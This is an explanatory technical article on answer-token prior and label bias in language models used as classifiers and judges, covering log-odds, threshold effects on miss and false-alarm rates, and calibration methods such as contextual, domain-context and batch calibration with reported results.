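# Prior bias in answer tokens when language models issue classification verdicts

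## How a preference for an answer token can decide a verdict

Developers often use a large language model as a classifier. They give it an item, such as a user's message or another model's answer, and ask a question about it with a fixed set of allowed replies. The model's reply is its verdict, which might be "Yes" or "No", "safe" or "unsafe", a letter, or a score from 1 to 5. Developers use these verdicts to decide which requests a chatbot will refuse and which of two models is better, and some also use them as rewards in training.

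A model may favour one of the allowed replies regardless of what the item contains. This preference, called the answer-token prior, leads the model to give some labels too often and others too rarely, which is known as label bias. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) found substantial label bias across ten language models and 279 classification tasks.

### From token scores to a verdict

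A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to a classification question, so the developer keeps only the allowed answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the next token is "safe" with probability 0.60 and "unsafe" with probability 0.22, which leaves 0.18 for everything else. The rescaled probability of "unsafe" is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.60), or about 0.27, so the verdict is "safe".

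Each answer can be spelled several ways, with or without a capital or a leading space, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express "yes" and of all those that express "no" before rescaling. Rescaling also hides how much probability the two answers had in total. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same two-to-one preference as 0.60 and 0.30, although in the first case the model would most likely have written something else. To guard against this, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

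A first-token readout takes the verdict from these probabilities before the model writes anything. The developer can instead let the model write its answer directly, or let it reason in text before answering. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, compares these two written forms, allowing up to 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one.

The first-token readout and the directly written answer usually agree when the model was going to open with an allowed answer anyway, but they differ when it was not. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked five small judge models to pick the better of two responses by writing a single character. On 12% to 49% of the pairs, three judges from the Qwen3 family would have begun with some other token. When forced to choose on those pairs, they mostly picked the response that came first in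 the prompt. This sharply raised the measured preference for a position but hardly changed accuracy in most conditions, because the judges were near chance on such pairs under either readout. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found more bias towards particular options in first-token probabilities than in written answers on multiple-choice questions.

When a model reasons before giving a verdict, a preference for an answer may influence the verdict well before the answer token appears. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field, and concluded that the verdict token only records a decision the model has already made in its reasoning. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked how such a decision forms by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the verdict at that point. For one harmless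 message, the probability of "unsafe" was 9% at the start of the reasoning and 99% at the end.

### A prior plus evidence

These probabilities are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of "unsafe" are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "safe". Zero means the two are equally likely, and positive values favour "unsafe". In the example above, the log-odds are ln(0.22/0.60), or about −1.0. Log-odds rank items in the same order as the rescaled probabilities, but, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out, they make it easier to distinguish items whose probabilities are all close to 1.0.

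On this scale a simple model of the verdict is a sum:

log-odds of "unsafe" for item x = b + e(x)

Here b is the answer-token prior and e(x) is the evidence the model draws from the item. Suppose the evidence is +0.5, which points mildly towards "unsafe", and the prior is −1.5. The log-odds are then −1.0, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + exp(1.0)) = 0.27, and the verdict is "safe". With b at zero, the same evidence would have given a probability of 0.62 and the correct verdict, "unsafe".

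The form of the sum comes from Bayes' theorem, under which the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its log-odds before the data plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a language model, the sum is an idealisation. Only the total is observable, so adding 1 to b and subtracting 1 from every e(x) changes nothing that can be observed. Fixing b therefore requires a convention about what counts as no evidence. One convention replaces the item with a placeholder such as "N/A", and another averages over a batch of real items. With more than two allowed answers, each answer has its own b.

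### What a constant prior changes, and what it leaves alone

Suppose b is the same for every item. The table shows four invented items at three values of b, using the usual rule that positive log-odds mean "unsafe".

| True label | e(x) | b = 0 | b = −1.5 | b = +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | +2.5 | +2.5, unsafe | +1.0, unsafe | +3.5, unsafe |
| unsafe | +0.5 | +0.5, unsafe | −1.0, safe (miss) | +1.5, unsafe |
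| safe | −0.5 | −0.5, safe | −2.0, safe | +0.5, unsafe (false alarm) |
| safe | −2.0 | −2.0, safe | −3.5, safe | −1.0, safe |

The items are in the same order in all three columns, but the cutoff moves, which changes the errors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch for misbehaviour, defines the miss rate as the share of truly bad items that the monitor passes and the false alarm rate as the share of benign items that it flags. A negative b raises the miss rate and lowers the false alarm rate, and a positive b does the reverse.

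This matters because a very common score for classifiers does not depend on the cut. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting one half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Adding b to every item's score changes none of these pairwise comparisons, so the AUROC stays the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that this holds for any change of scores that preserves their strict order. In the table, the AUROC is 1 in every column, even the one where the model misses half the unsafe items.

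Real models can be much worse than that. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, and anyone reading only the answers would conclude that it could not do the task. Yet the log-odds behind those answers had an AUROC of 0.89, even though they were all on the "YES" side of zero. A single new threshold, fitted on some logical structures and tested on others, raised accuracy to 81%.

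GPT-3 shows a milder version of this bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that, for one sentiment prompt, requiring a probability of 0.68 for "Positive" instead of 0.5 would have made the classifier 94% accurate. This raises the threshold by about 0.75 in log-odds.

Signal detection theory, an older framework from psychology that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, makes the same split. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells signal from noise, and the criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a signal. A constant b shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity.

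### When one correction is not enough

b varies with the prompt and dataset, so it can't be measured once for a model and subtracted everywhere. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) estimated correction terms for 12 open-weight models and then applied each term to a different model, dataset or prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit in both accuracy and bias. About 10% of transfers between models succeeded, about 10% between prompts, and 22% between datasets. In the logic experiment, the fitted threshold gave accuracies of 77% to 83% on other phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offset differed substantially.

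If b varies between prompts, someone has to measure it again for each one. Variation between items is a more serious problem. If long messages pull a model towards "safe" regardless of their content, a long unsafe message can score below a short safe one. No single threshold can then classify both correctly, and the AUROC falls.

Laubrock's experiment gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Laubrock asked six base models, and the assistants trained from them, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. One sentence in the prompt put the share of AI texts at either 20% or 80%. For an ideal observer, changing the share from 20% to 80% adds ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 to the log-odds of every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and by nearly the same amount for each text. In five of the six assistants, they shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied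 considerably from text to text. Some of the increase reflects log-odds that had grown more extreme in general, but the sentence should still have shifted the log-odds of every text by the same amount.

Changing b also cannot help when the evidence has the wrong sign. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with the arbitrary letters A and B in the logic task, a model with 4 billion parameters ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards under one order of the options, with an AUROC of 0.03. Shifting the threshold left the model at chance.

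### When a lean is correct

A good classifier should often have a nonzero b. If 1% of the items in a stream are unsafe, the log-odds of "unsafe" before reading an item should be ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. Evidence of +0.5 should raise the log-odds to −4.1, a probability of 1.6%.

The earlier model's prior of −1.5 is right for a stream in which 18% of items are unsafe. The model leans too far towards "safe" on a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe items, and not far enough in the 1% stream. Whether a lean is an error therefore depends on the target share of unsafe items, which has to be stated. Many studies of label bias use balanced test sets and take equal shares as the target, which is reasonable for measurement but would be a poor choice for most monitors.

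Some monitors classify data in which positive cases are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare", so small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate how rarity affects a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones. Its flags are right 89% of the time when half the cases are positive, but less than 1% of the time when one case in a thousand is positive.

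The correct prior can also change while the model stays the same. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, imagine a bank where one customer message in ten is a complaint until a service outage makes it four in ten, a change they call prevalence shift. The correct prior for "complaint" rises from −2.2 to −0.4 in log-odds, so a model that had it right is now off by 1.8. If the new base rate is known, the score can be corrected by subtracting the log-odds of the old rate and adding those of the new one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that any error in the original score keeps its size in log-odds through this adjustment, though not in probability.

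Unequal error costs are another reason to move the threshold. In one of the constructed scenarios from Baygin and colleagues, a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 raises the share of positive cases caught from 82% to 95% and cuts the total cost by about a third, though it produces many more false alarms. A monitor with that threshold flags more cases than the base rate would justify, as its designer intended.

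### Label bias and confidence calibration

The word "calibration" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Confidence calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so 80% of the verdicts given with 80% probability are right. Several methods for removing label bias also have "calibration" in their names. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced one of these methods, compare it to zeroing a weighing scale and say that its aim differs from that of confidence calibration.

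Doubling every item's log-odds makes all the probabilities more extreme but changes no signs, so every verdict stays the same. A change in b, by contrast, alters the verdicts. Baygin and colleagues multiplied well-calibrated log-odds by 0.5, 1 and 2 in 5,000 simulated cases. Accuracy was 76.9% and the AUROC 0.825 each time, but the probabilities were too close to 50% at 0.5, about right at 1 and too extreme at 2.

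The two faults can occur together, since a wrong b also distorts the probabilities. But a model with well-calibrated confidence can still give useless verdicts. If 1% of the items in a stream are unsafe, a model that gives every item a 1% probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but never flags anything.

### Two measures of label bias

The most direct check is recall for each true label, which is the share of unsafe items that the model calls unsafe and the share of safe items that it calls safe. Overall accuracy can hide low recall for one label. In the stream where 1% of items are unsafe, a model that always answers "safe" is 99% accurate, with a recall of 100% for safe items and zero for unsafe ones.

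The other measure compares label shares. If G(y) is the true share of label y and M(y) is the share of verdicts in which the model gives it, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ Σ |G(y) − M(y)|

with the sum running over all labels. It is zero when the shares match and never exceeds one. Suppose 50 of 100 items are unsafe and the model flags 20, all of them correctly. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Recall is 40% for unsafe items and 100% for safe ones.

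Neither measure is enough alone. A model that flags 50 of those items at random has an expected distance near zero, even though it can't tell which items to flag. The model that always answers "safe" in the 1% stream has a distance of only 0.01, because only 1% of the items are unsafe. Low recall for one label can result from weak evidence as well as from a prior.

Researchers also compute the distance from average probabilities instead of counted verdicts, and the two methods can give different results. Reif and Schwartz describe a model whose average probabilities for the two labels are only slightly apart, at 55% and 45%. If the first label's probability is slightly above one half on every item, the model gives the same verdict every time. They recommend reporting a measure based on probabilities together with one based on accuracy for each label.

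## GPT-3 and the "N/A" test

Zhao and colleagues started the practice of measuring an answer-token prior by giving the model nothing to judge. They worked with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called few-shot learning. To classify a film review, a user would write "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative", then "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive", then the new review followed by "Sentiment:". The verdict was whichever of the two labels GPT-3 gave a higher probability as the next word.

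The experiments covered GPT-3 at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters and the older GPT-2 at 1.5 billion. Six datasets were classification tasks. In SST-2, the model labels a film review as positive or negative. AGNews has four news topics, TREC has six question types, and DBPedia has 14 categories such as "company" and "film". In CB and RTE, the model judges whether a passage supports a statement, with three possible answers in CB and two in RTE. The remaining tasks had open answers. In LAMA, the model supplies facts such as a person's birthplace, while in ATIS and MIT Movies it extracts a detail from a sentence, such as an airline or a director.

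### Accuracy that depended on the order of examples

Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four SST-2 examples in the prompt could raise the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

Rewording the prompt did not fix this. The team wrote 14 more formats for SST-2, and although some did better on average, accuracy under every format still varied widely with the choice of examples. Adding examples did not reliably fix it either. The variation remained high with 16 examples, and on DBPedia, going from no examples to one lowered the small model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

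A model that couldn't tell good reviews from bad ones would do poorly in every order. The swings suggest that the model could often distinguish them and that the prompt was shifting its answer-token prior.

### Three sources of the preference

Zhao and colleagues traced the preference to three tendencies. One is majority label bias, in which the model favours the label that appears most often among the examples. When one label outnumbered the other in an SST-2 prompt, the small model strongly favoured it, although the test reviews were evenly split. In the extreme case of a single example, the model frequently repeated that example's label, which explains the drop on DBPedia. The open-ended tasks had the same problem. With four examples from LAMA, 50.2% of the small model's answers repeated one of the example answers, when only 24.7% should have.

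Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the effect of the majority label. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. On LAMA, the model overused the answers from the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, those from the third by 14 and those from the fourth by 16.

Common token bias comes from pretraining rather than the prompt, because the model favours words that were frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of items in its 14 categories, yet GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, the frequency of a label's name on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it, which leaves more than half of the variation between labels unexplained.

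Newer models raise further doubts about word frequency as the explanation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the number of examples per label equal or within one. Many combinations of model and label pair collapsed, meaning that the model gave almost every item the same label. One model, Qwen3.5, answered "unsafe" to at least 97% of an evenly split set of safety items, regardless of the order of the examples. Among 14 collapsed cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the model favored the more frequent word in seven, no better than chance. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. So a word can carry a prior of its own, but developers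 can't determine it from word frequency.

Majority label bias also appears in models newer than GPT-3. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that when vision-language models read medical images, their share of positive predictions rises almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) repeats the four-example test on SST-2 with a newer family of models and finds weaker effects in larger and instruction-tuned versions.

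A related effect occurs when a model judges many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a history of verdicts that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no", then a new item. The history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model had wavered without any history. Five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty. Temkit treats this as a separate phenomenon because the earlier turns are whole exchanges instead of labelled demonstrations. The effect also lacks the recency pattern, since five skewed turns had the same influence anywhere in a fifty-turn conversation.

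### Contextual calibration step by step

For GPT-3, it turned out to matter little which of the three tendencies was at work. Their combined result was usually a simple shift in the output probabilities, like the one behind the sentiment prompt that needed a threshold of 0.68 instead of 0.5. Finding that threshold took labelled reviews, however, and people use few-shot prompts precisely because they have hardly any labelled data. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a way to estimate the shift without labels. Their method, contextual calibration, has four steps:

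1. Keep the prompt and its examples as they are, put "N/A" where the item should go, and read the probabilities of the label names, rescaled to sum to one.
2. Do the same with "[MASK]" (a placeholder that some other models use for a hidden word) and with an empty string, then average the three results. Call the average p_cf, for "content-free".
3. Run the real item through the same prompt to get its probabilities p, and divide each label's probability by that label's entry in p_cf.
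4. Rescale the results to sum to one and choose the largest.

In matrix form, step 3 is

q = W p, with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹

where diag(p_cf) is a matrix with the entries of p_cf on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The full formula in the paper is softmax(Wp + b), with b set to zero. (This b is a vector of additive terms for the labels, separate from the prior b of the previous section.) The softmax is another way of making the results sum to one, and it never changes which label is largest. Because W is diagonal, the method has one multiplier for each label and cannot mix evidence between labels.

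The paper reports that GPT-3, given the two film reviews quoted above as examples, assigned "N/A" a 61.8% probability of Positive and so 38.2% of Negative. Suppose a real review then gets 55% Positive, which makes the uncorrected verdict "Positive". Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching one for "N/A" gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for Negative. The rescaled probability of Positive is 0.89/(0.89 + 1.18), or 43%, so the verdict becomes "Negative".

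On the log-odds scale, the same step is a subtraction. The log-odds of "Positive" are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the review and ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 for "N/A". The difference is −0.28, which converts back to a probability of 43%. The value for "N/A" is an estimate of the prior, and the method subtracts it from every item's log-odds. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Guo and Yuan write several later corrections in the same form and show that they differ only in the reference point they subtract.

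The method assumes that a model with nothing to judge should split its probability evenly between the answers. This assumption suits a balanced test set, but when unsafe items are rare, the method would also remove a correct lean towards "safe".

Zhao and colleagues mention subtracting p_cf from the probabilities instead, with W as the identity matrix. Subtraction worked better than division for the open-ended tasks, where the model chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, but worse for classification.

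### Gains and losses

The table gives some of the results. Where the prompt contained examples, each figure is the average accuracy over five random sets of them.

| Task | Model | Examples in prompt | Uncalibrated (%) | Calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| AGNews | GPT-3 175B | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| DBPedia | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| DBPedia | GPT-3 2.7B | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
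| SST-2 | GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| RTE | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| ATIS, departure date | GPT-3 13B | 1 | 97.9 | 95.5 |
| CB | GPT-2 1.5B | 0 | 44.6 | 17.9 |

On AGNews without examples, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2%, which was 19.3 points higher than the uncalibrated model more than fifty times its size. Calibration also made results less variable in most cases. For the large model with four AGNews examples, the standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Exceptions included the small model with eight TREC examples, where the standard deviation rose from 8.0 to 11.4.

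Some cases showed no gain. On SST-2 with eight examples, the large model was already right more than 95% of the time, so there was little left to correct. On RTE, a two-way question, it was right only about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that its outputs carried only weak evidence of the right answer, which moving a threshold cannot strengthen.

GPT-2's collapse on CB probably has another cause. On the same dataset, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested a rule that always picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability without the question. The rule was right on 8.9% of the items, so one of the three labels must cover less than a tenth of them. A correction that targets equal thirds can easily assign such a rare label far too often.

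The same paper also complicates the most impressive result. Calibration had raised the large GPT-3's accuracy on AGNews from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues used their own prompt and got 75.4% from the same size of model without any correction. Much of the 30-point gain therefore came from correcting for one bad prompt. Calibration is still useful to someone who can't tell in advance which prompts are bad, but the gain is a poor measure of how biased GPT-3 was in general.

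To see how much accuracy calibration with blank inputs had missed, Zhao and colleagues used labelled validation data to search for the best possible diagonal W on AGNews. Contextual calibration, which used no labels, came close to that W's accuracy. The check covers only this dataset, but most of the remaining errors on it must have come from the evidence itself, which no per-label multiplier can fix.

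With later models, contextual calibration has mostly helped by making results on AGNews more consistent between runs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on AGNews with five examples. Calibration raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 83.8 to 84.0, but cut the standard deviation between runs from 6.2 to 2.3.

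They also describe a limit of the original method, which reads only the first token of each label. It judges the TREC label "Abbreviation" by the token "Ab", which could also begin "Ability", and it can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a label to fix this made results far worse, and on DBPedia the score fell from 83.4 without calibration to 1.0. A long label has a tiny probability after a blank input because it is long, so dividing by that probability enormously inflates the label's calibrated probability. Taking the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities before dividing raised the DBPedia score to 92.5 but lowered the AGNews score to 78.0.

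### Choosing the blank

The method does not determine which string counts as content-free. Zhao and colleagues compared several strings on SST-2 with one example in the prompt and on AGNews with none.

| Content-free input | AGNews (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none (uncalibrated) | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| "[MASK]" | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| average of these three | 66.5 | 79.0 |
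| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 64.5 | 79.3 |
| "nfjkhdvy84tr9bpuirvwe" | 65.5 | 78.4 |

Calibrating with any of the strings worked better than not calibrating, even with the two strings of apparently random characters. But the gain on SST-2 ranged from 2.6 points with "the" to 12.9 with "the man.", and the ranking of the strings changed between datasets. "The man." was the best choice for SST-2 but one of the three worst for AGNews. The authors chose the average of three strings because it did best on AGNews, then used it for all the other tasks.

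If all of these strings were neutral, they would give the same estimate of the prior and the same accuracy. The differences mean that some of them carry a little evidence of their own. Later work found this weakness to be serious in some settings. In Guo and Yuan's tests, contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed cases. Researchers have still applied the method to safety classifiers with some success.

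### Competition between wordings of one answer

Holtzman and colleagues reached a similar correction from a different problem, multiple-choice questions whose answers are phrases. The usual practice was to choose the phrase to which the model gave the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that isn't on the list, and "Whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "Puddle". They called this surface form competition, because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed total of probability. A rare wording can therefore lose even when the idea is right.

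Their remedy is to score each answer by how much the question raises its probability:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is usually just the end of the question. For "The bar closed because", it is the word "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" after the full prompt. But people also write "it was crowded" after "because" in many other contexts, and "it was 3 AM" scored higher after each probability was divided by its probability under the neutral prompt. The logarithm of this score is a form of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated.

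This method uses the same division as contextual calibration but a different blank input. Contextual calibration keeps the examples in the prompt, so its estimate includes the majority label and recency biases those examples cause. In tests without examples, the word "because" can measure little beyond a general preference for common phrases.

With the largest GPT-3, this score was the best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. It also beat contextual calibration on four of the five datasets where Holtzman and colleagues could compare the two. The exception was SST-2, where it reached 71.4% and contextual calibration reached 75.8%. However, they took the contextual calibration figures from the earlier paper, and the uncalibrated scores show that the prompts differed, so the comparison partly reflects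 the difference in prompts.

The rule lowered the largest model's accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock textbook phrases, so a phrase that is likely in general is also more likely to be right. Dividing by its general probability therefore discards useful information.

It is less clear whether competition between wordings explains the gains. To remove that competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same sentence after each possible answer. Raw probability and the corrected score then had to give identical results, because the correction divides every option by the same number. Holtzman and colleagues took the match as evidence for their explanation, but it would have occurred whether or not they were right. The better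 test is whether raw probability does better on the reversed questions than on the originals. It did so for only four of the eight models, and for the largest model accuracy fell slightly, from 85.2% on the originals to 83.6% on the reversed questions.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) bounded the effect by subtracting the total probability of the listed answers from 1. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. If "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so adding all of it to "Puddle" would not change the verdict. When the prompt listed the options and included two examples, competition from other wordings could have affected at most 5% of the verdicts of instruction-tuned models.

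They also found that the scoring rule of Holtzman and colleagues always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally hurt the strongest models they tested when the prompt listed them. For instruction-tuned models, they advise listing the options and not adjusting the probabilities. The GPT-3 team had tried a version of the rule, with "Answer:" or "A:" as the neutral prompt, and by Wiegreffe and colleagues' count it helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

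A full correction may be too strong. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, writes the rule as a subtraction of log-probabilities but subtracts only a fraction of the neutral term. The more the question changes the model's next-word predictions, the smaller the fraction. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the full subtraction lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 70.7% to 60.0%, while the partial one raised it to 71.6%. On COPA's test questions, correcting the probabilities of individual tokens, as contextual calibration does, cut accuracy from 74.2% to 58.6%, while correcting whole answers in full raised it to 79.2%.

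Surface form competition matters less for monitoring classifiers, because their prompts normally name the allowed answers. But the named answers can still be unequally likely. When the item is blank, a model can put 90% of its probability on "safe" and 9% on "unsafe", leaving only 1% for everything else.

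## When the blank input is not neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that a model's response to an input with nothing to judge reflects only its preference among the answers. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption seems to fail badly on QNLI. In this task, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the label for yes is "entailment". Zhou and colleagues observed that the model leans towards "entailment" when the prompt is blank, with "N/A" in place of both the question and the sentence. They suggest that the model treats the two identical strings as a match, in which case the blank prompt does contain something to judge.

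Such an error affects every verdict. Suppose a model has no bias toward either label but gives the "N/A" pair an 80% probability of "entailment", which is 1.39 in log-odds. Contextual calibration subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds of every real pair. A pair the model correctly put at 70% then falls to 37%, and its verdict changes to "not entailment".

Zhou and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of a Google language model, with one labelled example per class in the prompt. Contextual calibration cut its accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%. The identical strings can't be the whole explanation, because the same correction raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L from 64.7% to 69.7%. Across the study's 13 datasets, it lowered accuracy on nine for the small model and raised it on nine for the large one. The direction of the error is also puzzling, because dividing by an estimate that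 leans towards "entailment" should push verdicts away from that label, yet they describe the corrected predictions as biased towards it. The estimate was clearly wrong for PaLM 2-S on this task, but the reason is less certain.

Single texts have a similar problem. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on "N/A" systematically biased it towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. By the same arithmetic, GPT-J must have treated "N/A" as more negative than a truly neutral text. Replacing "N/A" with one random English word improved its average results.

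### Random words from the task's own texts

Fei and colleagues also found a preference that no generic blank could reveal. They call it domain-label bias because it comes from the vocabulary of the task. On a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral" in nearly equal numbers, GPT-J had no preference when its input was random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from the tweets. They suggest that the ordinary vocabulary of medical notes might similarly make a model favour "sick" over "healthy" for every patient.

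Their correction, domain-context calibration, pools the words of the unlabelled test texts and draws words at random until it has a text of average length. It repeats this M times (20 in the experiments) and averages the model's answers:

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | random text j)

The verdict for a real item x is the label with the largest p(y | x) / p̄(y). This is the same division as in contextual calibration, with a different estimate of the prior.

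Fei and colleagues tested it on 24 datasets with GPT-J and on a subset of them with the largest GPT-3. They report that macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, improved by an average of 20% with GPT-J and 18% with GPT-3. The table gives the average scores on three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, covering hate, irony and offensive language.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
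|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

More examples in the prompt did little for the uncorrected models here. Without any examples, contextual calibration made both models much worse.

A text of random words from hateful and neutral tweets, however, will usually contain some abusive words, which are evidence of hate. Domain-context calibration therefore compares each tweet with a scrambled mixture of all the tweets, which makes sense when the two classes are about equally common. In a pool with few hateful tweets, the mixture would contain less abuse, and the estimated prior would change even though the model had not.

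Random words also work poorly as blank inputs in tasks with two texts. On QNLI, domain-context calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental relations between a scrambled question and a scrambled sentence.

### Averaging over real items

Batch calibration, the method Zhou and colleagues proposed, has no artificial inputs at all. It averages the model's answers over a batch of M real items, whose labels nobody needs to know:

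p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | xᵢ)

Each item's probabilities are then p(y | x) / p̄(y), rescaled to sum to one. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead subtracted an average log-probability, which gives a slightly different cutoff.

This should work when the evidence for one label cancels the evidence for the other across the batch. In the log-odds model from the first section, the log-odds of an item are b + e(x), so their average over a batch is b plus the average evidence. If the average evidence is zero, subtracting the batch average removes the prior exactly.

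| Method | QNLI, PaLM 2-S (%) | 13 datasets, PaLM 2-S (%) | QNLI, PaLM 2-L (%) | 13 datasets, PaLM 2-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 56.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch calibration | 82.5 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models and needs no extra calls to the model. It also made the choice of label words matter less. Across ten pairs of label words for RTE, some of them emoji, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 81.2% before correction and from 70.0% to 84.1% after. The figures in the table come from averaging over the whole test set, but about ten unlabelled items were enough for good performance.

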